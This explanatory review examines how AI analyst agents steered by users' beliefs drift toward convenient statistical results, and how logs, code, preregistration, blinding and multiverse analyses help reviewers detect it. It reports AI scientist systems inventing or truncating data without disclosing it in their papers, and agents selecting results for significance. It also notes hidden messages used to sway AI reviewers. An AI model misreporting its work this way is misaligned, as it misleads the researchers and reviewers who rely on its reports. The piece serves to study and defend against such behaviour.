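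Finally, Miao and colleagues measured the difference between two opposed camps, while Alizadeh and colleagues measured the difference between one camp and neutral runs. If opposed beliefs shift results equally far in opposite directions, the first difference is twice the second. With only 20 runs per condition, Alizadeh and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The studies suggest that a belief mentioned once in an ordinary request has a small effect on the models tested so far, and that the effect grows when the agent searches through many results and then has to choose one. To confirm this, a study would have to vary the belief, the length of the search and the reporting rule separately with the same model. Until then, the length of the search is the explanation with the most direct support, because Miao and colleagues saw the gap grow round by round.

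A user who tells a coding agent their view, asks for more and more variations and then requests "the best model" has recreated most of the conditions of the persona experiment. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the question in a neutral, a hopeful and a sceptical form to see whether the conclusion changes. A change means that something other than the data is influencing the conclusion. Even if the conclusion stays the same, all three runs may share a bias unrelated to the user's wishes.

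### How quickly findings about models expire

All of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, which is normal in this field. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined more than 1,800 comparative studies of language models and found that the models were typically 474 days old when a study appeared online. The typical age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Readers often cannot correct for a model's age, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers examined in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) give the date of the evaluation.

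Model behaviour can change a good deal in a year and a half. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports experiments from mid-2024 on whether models trust human experts or algorithms more. When the researchers repeated them in January 2026 with newer models from the same families, the models behaved noticeably differently, and the average gap in trust had almost gone. The difference between simpler and more complex models was still in the same direction.

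Resistance to pressure seems to change in the same way. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran identical tests on models released over four years and found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, and how it does so depends on the company that built it. The 34 and 66 points that Bertran and colleagues measured in 2025 models should therefore not be used as estimates for current models.

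It is unclear whether newer models are easier or harder to sway. Allen and Peterson's trend suggests they are easier. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model than any they tested, mostly resisted the request for a compelling result with the restaurant data, though not in the simulated trials.

How far an analyst can be steered depends on the data, and a new AI model does not change that. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 4,392 statistical models of the immigration data passed review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. An analyst that looks for a positive estimate will find one in more than a quarter of the analyses that a reviewer would accept.

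## What reviewers can see in reports, code and logs

A reviewer who wants to know how an AI analyst reached its result can read the report, the code behind the reported numbers, or the analysis log. Journals mostly judge the paper, sometimes with its code. The log is much longer and is rarely shared.

### Opposed analyses under review

Miao and colleagues tested what reviewers can tell from the level of detail in a typical published report. Codex, running GPT-5.4, judged all 160 main findings from their agents with opposed beliefs. People with PhD-level statistical training judged 40 of them, without knowing that an AI had done the work or which persona it had. Each reviewer received the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the chosen model, covering its outcome, sample, controls and standard errors, and decided whether the analysis contained an error serious enough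 to make the estimate untrustworthy.

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three people judged each of the 40 analyses in the smaller sample, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

The experts often disagreed. On average, each passed 69% of the analyses, and their agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that pass rate, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two experts gave the same verdict roughly 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree about 57% of the time, so knowing one expert's verdict barely helps predict another's.

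The AI reviewer and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses. The published agreement figures imply that the AI passed 29 analyses, including five of the nine that the human majority rejected. They also imply that it rejected seven that the majority accepted, so it was not simply more lenient.

Stricter reviewers would still have trouble detecting selection. On all four questions, the AI reviewer passed the two opposed personas at similar rates, so knowing that a report passed hardly helps identify which belief the agent started with. Reviewers were also told that a different defensible measure, sample or model "is a different reasonable analysis, not a mistake". This rule is fair, because otherwise reviewers would fail any analysis they would have done differently. But it also lets an analyst pick the most convenient of several acceptable measures and still pass.

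Two example summaries from the immigration data show how little information a reviewer gets. One analysis used a single survey question, about the government's duty to provide jobs, with 35 countries and the surveys from 2006 and 2016, two of the five available. The other averaged all six questions and used 32 countries and the surveys from 1985, 1996 and 2006. Neither summary gives a reason for leaving out the other years or mentions whether the agent had tried them, although each agent had fitted 100 models before choosing one. The summaries also omit the estimate, which prevents reviewers from favouring results they like but also from noticing an implausible one.

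The pass rates may be somewhat inflated, because another AI agent had checked each chosen analysis before the review and corrected its method of calculating uncertainty where necessary.

A description of the method contains clues about the result. Miao and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on the 4,392 immigration models that had passed review, using only their descriptions, sample sizes and numbers of countries. Given one model with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the classifier correctly identified which was which 92% of the time. This figure may be too high, because similar models from the same run could appear in both the training and test data. A human reviewer also doesn't have thousands of alternative analyses to compare with. Still, the finding suggests that an agent that knows the data well could steer the result through its choice of method alone.

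Newer agents may produce less of this slant for reviewers to miss. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, the original model, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. However, GPT-6-Luna still selected results for their significance when asked for a compelling finding.

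### What the code adds

Code settles many questions that a report leaves open. In the reproduction test by Alizadeh and colleagues, the original code resolved all four of the undocumented choices that had misled the agents. *ForkSCOPE* estimates how common such gaps are from analyses of the football data, 204 of which Bertran and colleagues had generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 of which came from human teams.

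The ForkSCOPE system uses language models to map the decisions in a collection of analyses. It separates the passages of each script that make an analytic decision from those that do something else, such as load a file or draw a chart. It also divides the report into claims, then links each decision in the code to any claim that describes it. Decisions with no matching claim count as silent. ForkSCOPE found 3,946 decisions across the 223 analyses, or about 18 each.

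| | AI analyses | Human analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the code that the report alone reveals | 64% | 53% |
| Agreement with the code when the report mentions a decision | 92% | 85% |
| Decisions a reader would recover correctly | about 59% | about 45% |

(The last row multiplies the first two.)

Only 7 to 9% of decisions were not mentioned at all. Most of the others counted as missing are presumably mentioned in the report, but too vaguely for a reader to work out what the code did. For example, "We removed incomplete records" could describe a script that drops every player without a position or one that drops only players without a skin-tone rating.

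AI analysts did better than people on both measures, but 19 human scripts are too few for a firm comparison, and the system recovered decisions less reliably from human scripts. The silent-decision rate is also uncertain, because it roughly doubled when a different Claude model did the reading, and the developers have not established which figure is more accurate. An average analysis contains one or two silent decisions at the lower rate and about three at the higher rate.

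A silent decision matters only if it can change the conclusion. The developers grouped the decisions into 317 questions with mutually exclusive answers, such as how to treat players with no skin-tone rating. Seventeen of these questions came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially. Among the answers, the method of calculating standard errors contributed most to predicting whether an AI analyst would declare the hypothesis supported. The answers hardly predicted the size of the estimate. The human teams had likewise disagreed more about significance than about size.

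A reviewer with little time could therefore start with the standard errors and the missing ratings. But the evidence for this order is only correlational, because nobody assigned the choices at random. Some runs also had instructions to look for support, which could have affected both the methods and the verdicts.

A fixed checklist would miss many analytic choices. About 60% of the questions that came up most often had no counterpart in the list of decisions that Bertran and colleagues had used for the same analyses. For example, the open-ended approach revealed scripts that switched off all software warnings. A reader of the report would not know this, and someone who reran the script would see no warnings.

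Code also leaves a large gap, because the script an analyst hands over usually contains only the reported analysis. Miao and colleagues told their agents to write a final script that reproduced only the chosen model, without comments. Anyone could run it and get exactly the reported number, but it would not include the other 99 models. ForkSCOPE likewise found searches through specifications outside the delivered code. Even a folder with every saved script is not a full record, because an agent can run a regression directly from the command line.

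### Detecting flaws with and without logs

Logs fill much of this gap. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs help when checking the work of two AI scientist systems, which are agents that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. The systems had to develop programs that sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Such a program learns from one part of the data, and the researcher holds back another part, the test data, for a final check. A researcher who tries many programs on the test data and reports only the best score exaggerates how well the program works, much as an analyst who reports only the smallest of many p-values exaggerates the evidence for a finding.

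For each of four flaws, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each project for the flaw twice, once with only the paper and once with the paper, code and logs.

| Flaw | Caught from the paper | False alarms from the paper | Caught with code and logs | False alarms with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy test problems | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
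| Letting test data into the training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the best of several test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. In the last row, which is the closest to selection on results, the code and logs doubled the share of flawed projects that the auditor caught without adding many false alarms.

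The auditor would be less useful where the flaw is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports present the best of several results. With code and logs, the auditor would catch 67 of them but also flag 243 sound reports, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Of the 690 reports it cleared, 33 would have the flaw. At these rates, a flag would justify little more than reading the log.

Several features of the experiment make it hard to apply these rates to an ordinary data analysis. The auditor received the code and logs together, so the results don't show how much the logs contributed. It was also told which flaw to look for. Luo and colleagues had to plant some of the flaws, including the leaks of test data, by editing the code and altering the logs to match, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. But the auditor was a 2025 model, and a current one would probably do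 better.

Some problems were plain in the logs and code. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test data, which limits a legitimate score to about 80% or 70%. Four papers by one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores of 97% or more. In those runs the system had used only part of the supplied data or had made up its own. The other system, Agent Laboratory, also invented a dataset in one run. The log recorded that this was to speed up training or prototyping, but the paper did not mention it.

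A log can also show that a suspicious-looking choice was not biased. Luo and colleagues offered the systems two equally good measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one would look better than the other. In all 20 runs where the prompt listed a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure. It was the more flattering one in half of those runs, so a reader of the paper might have suspected the system of picking it for that reason. The logs show that the system chose the measure while planning, before it had any results, and made the same choice when the measure was unflattering. It seems to have chosen the measure because it was listed first, which is a poor reason but does not favour better-looking results.

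When a choice comes after the results, the log alone cannot show whether the choice depended on them. To test this, Luo and colleagues had each system choose the best of five candidate projects, then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 picked the project with the best training results 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% after it. The share of picks going to the project with the worst training results, which now had the best test score, rose from 0% to 49%. Replaying an agent on subsamples to correct its p-value also relies on rerunning the system with changed data.

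### What a complete log leaves out

An agent's choice of method before seeing any results is weaker evidence than it looks if the agent already expects a particular result. Suppose an AI analyst has learned from published work that yearly migration figures tend to produce positive estimates in the immigration data, and its user hopes for a positive estimate. It can choose that measure at once, run one regression and report it. The log would be short and contain no discarded results, because the search for a favourable measure had already happened in the published work. Replaying the agent on subsamples would not reveal this either, because it would choose yearly migration every time, regardless of the data.

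AI analysts can recognise well-known datasets, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes did with the restaurant data. A reviewer can disguise a public dataset, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, and check whether the analyst makes the same choice. The disguise may fail if the analyst recognises the numbers themselves.

Each log also covers only one run, so it doesn't show whether the user discarded earlier runs. A head teacher could discard runs without meaning to deceive anyone. People restart sessions because of a crash, a badly worded request or an answer that seems odd, and an unwelcome answer is more likely to seem odd. A reader could discover the missing sessions only from a record that the head teacher doesn't control, such as one kept by the company that runs the model.

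An agent's comments in the log, such as GPT-6-Luna's "breadth check" in the immigration task, do not prove its motives. An auditor can also read the full log and still pass a steered run, as Bertran and colleagues' auditor often did.

If the auditor is a language model, hidden messages could also influence its judgement. Luo and colleagues cite cases in which researchers hid such messages in their papers to sway AI reviewers, with considerable success. They did not test whether AI scientist systems hide messages themselves. A log would be an easy place to hide one, because logs are long and people rarely read them.

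### How well people check

All of this assumes that someone reads the reports, code and logs. Codreanu and colleagues' figures on the time scientists spend checking AI output don't show how many errors the scientists find.

The largest experiment on checking research used studies done by people. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce results from published social science articles and looked for errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and the rest gave an AI minimal guidance and let it do the work.

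The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. Brodeur and colleagues also report that the teams without AI and the AI-assisted teams were both better than the AI-led teams at proposing and carrying out robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. That skill matters most for the choices discussed here, because a robustness check can show that an apparently sound result depends on one measure or one group of countries.

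In the published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AI assistance brought no measurable advantage and was associated with finding fewer major errors. This may be because people relax when an assistant has already looked at the code, though the overall results cannot confirm it. The AI reproduced 37% of results on its own, and Brodeur and colleagues see some value in this where human review would cost too much or there are too many papers.

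The working paper dates from 2025, so the models in the experiment are at least a year old, and current agents are much better at running and repairing code. The comparison also concerned errors and reproducibility, which a careful reader can check in the code, and did not test whether people can tell when an analyst chose a sound analysis because of its result.

A researcher who has worked alongside an AI may find its analysis harder to check than a stranger's article. In October, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published *Who's aligned to whom?*, a report on how AI agents shape experts' judgement calls in research. Gunsilius and colleagues list it among recent studies of this influence. If a researcher has come to share the agent's view of which countries belong in the sample, their approval is no longer an independent check on that choice.

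Better tools might help, but there is little evidence that they do. *ForkSCOPE* includes a viewer in which a reader can click on a decision and see the lines of code and the sentences behind it. The viewer shows which decisions contribute most to the variation in results but hides the direction in which each option moves the result, so that reviewers can't pick the options that suit them. Its developers have not yet tested it with users, so it is unknown whether people who use it find more problems than people who only read the script.

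### Screening papers when analyses are cheap

Editors face the same problem with far more reports. Luo and colleagues note that papers by AI scientist systems have already passed peer review at workshops of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and at the main ACL 2025 conference on language processing. People helped with these papers to varying degrees.

Gunsilius and colleagues describe *Editorial screening when science is cheap*, an April 2026 working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres, as a study of how editorial screening changes when specification searches take little effort. A simple calculation shows why it might change. Suppose researchers study 100 questions, of which 20 involve a real effect, and journals consider only results significant at the 5% level. If every researcher fixes one test in advance, and the test detects a real effect 80% of the time, editors receive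 16 true findings and 4 false ones.

Suppose agents instead search for a compelling finding. They report something significant for all 20 real effects and for 54% of the other 80 questions, which was Claude Opus 5.5's rate in the simulated trials without effects. Editors then receive 63 papers, of which 43 are false, so the share of true findings falls from 80% to 32%. A methods review that passes 86% of both true and false papers leaves editors with fewer papers, but about 32% of them are still true.

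The calculation exaggerates the problem for journals that require a plan in advance or publish null results. It also assumes that every agent is asked for a compelling finding. But the general point holds for any filter that true and false findings pass equally often.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require and audit the code and complete logs of AI-generated research. Their detection rates support this, since the paper alone gave the auditor almost no useful evidence. Researchers could still submit the log of their favourite run, and someone would have to pay for the audits. Extracting the decisions from one analysis of the football data cost $1.91 in model use, excluding human review, which is more than it cost Miao and colleagues' agents to produce a new analysis.

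## Checking a result by fixing choices in advance or running many analyses

A reviewer who cannot tell why an analyst chose one sound analysis over another can still check the result in other ways. One is to fix the choices before any results exist, so that the results cannot influence them. Another is to run many defensible analyses and see how much the conclusion depends on the choices.

### Written analysis plans

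Researchers who preregister a study publicly commit to its hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect the data. The head teacher with twelve pupils could do something similar before the summer test. She might plan to keep all twelve pupils, predict each pupil's summer score from their autumn score and whether they had a tutoring place, and conclude that tutoring helped only if the 95% confidence interval for its effect lies above zero. An analyst who follows this plan estimates an effect of 9 points and concludes that tutoring helped. The p-value of 0.03 needs no correction because the plan allowed only one analysis.

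Using an AI analyst adds choices that need to be fixed in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies in which AI models are the participants, and much of it would suit AI analysts too. Researchers using the template state the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting its result. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because a prompt chosen after fifteen attempts may have been chosen for giving the expected answer.

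Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number affects a model's estimates, to show why this history matters. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as a robustness check.

Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and Vaccaro counts this as early evidence that preregistration works. But researchers mostly decide for themselves whether to preregister, so some of the difference may arise because more careful researchers choose to do it.

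The main drawback of fixing choices in advance is the loss of flexibility. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, a fully specified prompt prevents the agent from choosing among analyses but also removes much of the reason for using an agent. Suppose the summer file has a 0 for an absent pupil and the head teacher's plan has no rule for absences. She must either follow the plan and get a nonsensical answer or depart from it, and in psychology even a reasonable departure can turn a confirmatory analysis into an exploratory one. She can add rules such as "exclude pupils who missed the test", but only for problems she foresees.

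A plan also has to come before the results. An AI analyst that finds the outcome data in its folder will usually open the file early, so a plan it writes afterwards offers little protection. Saving the plan before adding the outcome column is safer.

### Masked results and masked names

Analysis blinding lets the analyst work with the data without seeing the result. Someone alters the file, for example by shuffling the summer scores among the twelve pupils, and the analyst develops the code on the altered version. The analyst can still discover that a 0 means an absence or that one pupil appears twice. Once the code is final, the analyst runs it on the real file.

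*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration* describes an experiment within a project in which 120 teams studied religion and well-being. The project's summary, *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, reports that blinding took about as much work as preregistration and led to fewer departures from the plan. This makes sense, because the blinded teams had seen the data file's quirks before they settled on a method.

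Shuffling destroys the link between autumn and summer scores, so the analyst cannot check whether a straight line fits. The head teacher could keep that link by renaming the groups "A" and "B" instead, but her file also lists how many tutoring sessions each pupil attended, so an analyst would see at once which group had the tutoring.

Neither method helps if the AI can recall the published answer. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts recalled the published findings of the football study instead of analysing the file. For a more recent programming trial, the researchers reversed the hypothesis so that an analyst could not simply repeat the original conclusion.

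*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested how well a model could answer without the data. In 286 decisions about clinical outcomes, the model was right 78% of the time when it had both the names of the genes and diseases and a file of evidence. With meaningless codes in place of the names, it was right 53% of the time, about the same as always giving the more common answer. With the names and no evidence file, it was right 84% of the time. The codes also removed meaning that a model needs to interpret the numbers, so the lower score with codes does not prove that the model ignored the evidence. But a correct answer in this task did not show that the model had used the file.

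Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, turns such masking into a routine check:

1. Replace each name with a code, and use the same code wherever the name appears.
2. Look for other columns that could reveal the name, then rescale, group or drop them.
3. Shuffle the rows.
4. Give the masked and unmasked versions to the same model in separate sessions.
5. Compare the answers, then translate the codes back.

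In a test on bowel cancer data, Claude ranked the gene KRAS first when it could see the gene names, citing its "proven therapeutic tractability", which nothing in the table showed. When codes replaced the names, KRAS came fifth. Across four cancers, masking the names changed about three of the top 20 genes on average, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Both versions of each list contained the same approved drug targets. Cuccarese claims only that the comparison reveals how much the names influenced the model, not that the masked rankings are better.

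Step 2 is the hardest. A mutation rate of 42% in bowel cancer is enough to identify KRAS. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read descriptions of clinical trials with the treatment removed and guessed the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with 0.7% expected by chance.

### Held-back data

An analyst can also explore one part of the data freely, choose a single analysis, and test it on a part that nobody has looked at. Choosing the analysis from the first part then does not invalidate the p-value from the second.

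Holding back part of the file reduces statistical power. If a test on the full file would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the same test on half the file would detect it only about 51% of the time. A file of twelve pupils is too small to split. The held-back part also works only once, because an analyst who tries several analyses on it and reports the best is selecting on results again. If researchers have already published on the whole dataset, the model may have learned what it contains, and hiding half the rows would then achieve little.

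*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a staged way of fixing choices in advance, which follows the practice of large physics collaborations. The agents develop their analysis on simulated data, then check it on 10% of the real data. Other agents do most of the reviewing, but a person must read a draft and a checklist and give approval before the analysis agents see the full result.

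### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. This breaks down when researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts, because they can try any number of prompts on an existing model before they register one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this:

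1. Develop the procedure on current models.
2. Register the prompts, settings, tests and exclusion rules, together with a precise definition of which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which is presumably none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which is about half the time. They ran 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a "hack" whenever a configuration labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

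Configurations that hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol and registered the experiment in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the last model before that date, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model after it.

These rates are weaker evidence of a defence than they seem, because most configurations did not hack most models anyway. For the diaries, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold, and a configuration that had just worked crossed it again only 27% of the time. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so an earlier success still made another somewhat more likely. The diary threshold was also low. With 100 pairs of days, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only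 two of the 44 hacks reached that. Many of the others may have been small fluctuations that would have faded on any second measurement.

Researchers still need to register their analyses even if they wait for a newer model. Five of the 22 results for Grok 4.20 crossed a threshold, four of them with configurations that had not hacked the model before it, and a researcher who waited and then searched would have found them. A researcher could also secretly register many versions. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration, and that registries counter it by blocking near-duplicates or making entries public after a time. The wait for a newer model is short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registers on a random date.

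The protocol fits less well when an AI analyses a supplied dataset. Registering a prompt for the next model would stop a user from rewording the request until an answer suits them, but the new model could still search the data for a striking result. The user could also have found a convenient specification with an older model and written it into the registered prompt. Any competent newer model would then reproduce the same result.

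### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

In a multiverse analysis, an analyst runs all the reasonable specifications for a question and reports all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 for choices in data processing, and researchers now also use it for choices of model. A specification curve shows the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one.

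The head teacher's analyst could vary three choices: the outcome (summer score or gain), the control (none or autumn score) and whether to drop the pupil who came to only two sessions. That makes eight combinations. Two are redundant, because once the model controls for the autumn score, the gain and the summer score give the same estimate. The other six form a small specification curve:

| Estimate (points) | p-value | Outcome | Controls for autumn score | Pupils |
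|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.63 | Summer score | No | 11 |
| 4.0 | 0.57 | Summer score | No | 12 |
| 7.8 | 0.047 | Gain | No | 11 |
| 7.9 | 0.06 | Summer score | Yes | 11 |
| 9.0 | 0.03 | Summer score | Yes | 12 |
| 9.0 | 0.02 | Gain | No | 12 |

All six estimates are positive, and three are statistically significant. Dropping the pupil barely changes the estimate, but ignoring the autumn scores cuts it by about half. The head teacher now knows to ask a statistician whether the analysis should use the autumn scores.

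Running many analyses works as a check only if the analyst varies the choices that matter. An analyst who wanted a robust-looking result could use the gain in every analysis, vary only the number of pupils, and report that tutoring had a significant effect "in every sample". Thomas and colleagues make this objection to robustness checks in general, since whoever picks the checks can pick ones the result will pass.

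Adding more specifications does not by itself solve the problem. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on charting multiverse analyses, mentions one in political science with 3.6 billion specifications and argues that current charts make individual specifications hard to examine. Del Giudice and Gangestad, who object to treating unequal analyses as equals, warn that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole".

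### A multiverse for 324 finance papers

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) combine a multiverse with choices fixed in advance. They examined 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a new law or trading rule that affect some firms and not others. AI agents rebuilt each paper's data, reproduced its main estimate and then varied the analysis.

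The agents that built the data could not run a regression of any outcome on the treatment. Another agent listed every choice that could affect the estimate, typically 26 choices with 215 options. An auditing agent then rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid, rejecting, for instance, controls that the treatment affects. It combined the surviving options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid, typically of 192 specifications, and fixed the method for calculating p-values. No agent estimated an alternative specification until these steps were complete.

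On average, 68% of the specifications gave an effect in the published direction, but only 25% did so with a p-value below 0.10. For 50 of the 306 papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, changing a single choice took the claim from holding in at least half of the specifications to holding in at most a tenth. The most influential choice was most often the definition of the outcome variable.

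The 25% partly reflects how hard it was to rebuild the data. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, and where they failed, their sample usually differed in size from the published one. On average, 41% of specifications kept the claim when the main estimate had been reproduced, compared with 14% when it had not. Specifications closer to the original also kept the claim more often. Among reproduced claims where the agents could identify the paper's own specification, that specification kept the claim in 81% of cases. The share fell to 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more.

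Gao and Xiao do not think a credible finding must survive every specification, because some options add noise or slightly change what the estimate measures. They also worry that demanding perfect robustness would encourage authors to report only the checks that pass. Even without such a demand, the papers did not mention 42% of the choices that the agents rated as most threatening to the claim.

Fixing the grid in advance cannot remove what a model learned in training. The agents were not allowed to read critiques of the paper they were analysing, but the model's training data may have included some, and at least one of the experiments has a well-known reanalysis.

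### The m-value

A specification curve shows the spread but does not say how unusual one reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this. It is the share of defensible analysis paths that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled for a two-sided test:

m = 2 × min{Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t]}

D is the fixed dataset, and A is an analysis path drawn at random from a stated distribution of defensible paths. T is the result of running that path on D, such as a Z-statistic, and t is the reported result.

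Suppose a report gives Z = 3.1, and 12 of 1,000 defensible paths give 3.1 or more. The share on that side is 0.012, so the m-value is 2 × 0.012 = 0.024. The m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data would give such a result, whereas a p-value measures how often one fixed analysis would give such a result on new data. If analysts picked their paths at random from the stated distribution, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

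An m-value is an estimate. With 1,000 independent paths, the standard error here is 2 × √(0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000), or about 0.007, so the true value probably lies between 0.01 and 0.04. But an agent that tries 100 specifications in one run tends to try similar ones. If all 12 extreme results came from a single run, a new set of runs might contain none. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

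A procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap generates the paths. A language model writes personas with opposed beliefs and one with no stated belief, and several agents with each persona explore the data. The log includes every specification the agents try, not just the one they would report. An AI reviewer then removes specifications with major errors, and the rest form the reference distribution.

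For the immigration data, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications and cost about $100 in total. After quality control and review, 4,392 specifications remained, most with negative estimates. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. For effect sizes, the middle 95% covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Because the range is lopsided, a report with Z = −4 (p-value about 0.00006) is not unusual by this standard, while one with Z = 3 (p-value 0.003) falls in the extreme 5%. Someone who wanted a negative result could therefore pick a highly significant one without getting an unusual m-value. If an AI analyst picked the result, replay correction might still detect it.

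### Human results in the tails

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random choice. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' results.

They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, and it is, but there are other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and a different method can give an unusual result without any selective reporting. The agents' specifications had also passed a review for major errors, while the human ones had not, so some of the human results in the tails may be mistakes.

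### Whether the reference distribution can be trusted

An m-value depends on which paths are in the reference set and how common each one is. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 paths, 600 measure immigration by the share of foreign-born residents and 400 by yearly migration, and that 2 of the 600 and 10 of the 400 reach the reported result. The full set gives m = 0.024. Using only the paths based on the share of foreign-born residents would give 0.007, and using only those based on yearly migration would give 0.05. Agents with opposed personas favoured different measures of immigration, so the mix of personas affects m.

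*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) does not assume that the specifications in a multiverse are a random sample or that their frequencies are probabilities. Miao and colleagues accept part of the objection to these assumptions. They define the m-value relative to a declared distribution, call their procedure a diagnostic tool, and say that users must fix and report the agents, personas and prompts. They include opposed personas to reach analyses that a neutral agent might never try.

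M-values also depend on how strict the reviewer is. One human result in the immigration study had a Z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, which implies that around 66 of the agents' reviewed specifications were at least as negative. Z-statistics that large may come from standard errors that ignore the grouping of people by country. A stricter reviewer might have rejected those specifications, which would have narrowed the range of results and lowered the m-values of other negative reports.

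Miao and colleagues also rebuilt the distribution using Codex with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93, and for 93% of the human reports, both m-values fell on the same side of 0.05.

This agreement is reassuring, but less so than the 93% suggests. An m-value depends on a report only through its Z-statistic, so any two reference distributions with similar medians will rank the reports on each side of the median in the same order. High agreement is also easier to reach when few reports are extreme. If both systems flagged about 13.5% of the reports, then roughly a quarter of those flagged by one were not flagged by the other. The choice of system can therefore determine whether a report near the threshold is flagged.

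### Rare analyses and shared blind spots

A result can be unusual because the analysis behind it is better than the rest. In the school where the head gave tutoring to the weakest pupils, a plain comparison of summer scores gives an effect of −17 points, and controlling for the autumn score gives +8. If 985 of 1,000 analysts made the plain comparison and 15 controlled for the autumn score, the better estimate of +8 would have an m-value of 0.03.

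Miao and colleagues address this by defining the reference set to include only paths without major errors. A competent reviewer would exclude the plain comparison, and +8 would no longer look unusual. This works for clear mistakes but not for choices on which experts disagree, such as whether to control for a footballer's league. For those choices, the reference set reflects what most analysts do. A small m-value is therefore a good reason to ask why the analyst chose that path, but a convincing reason given before the results were known should outweigh the small m-value.

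Gao and Xiao rely more on judging each option than on counting how often analysts choose it. Their auditor sometimes excluded the method used in the paper it was auditing. Restoring those methods raised the average share of specifications in which the claim held only from 23% to 26%, so these exclusions do not explain most of the fragility they found.

Language models can still make the same error of judgement every time. In the finance study, different agents wrote and checked each step, but all ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may overlook field-specific knowledge or share blind spots from their training. Using agents from two companies does not solve this, since Claude Code and Codex both missed some of the human teams' choices with the immigration data.

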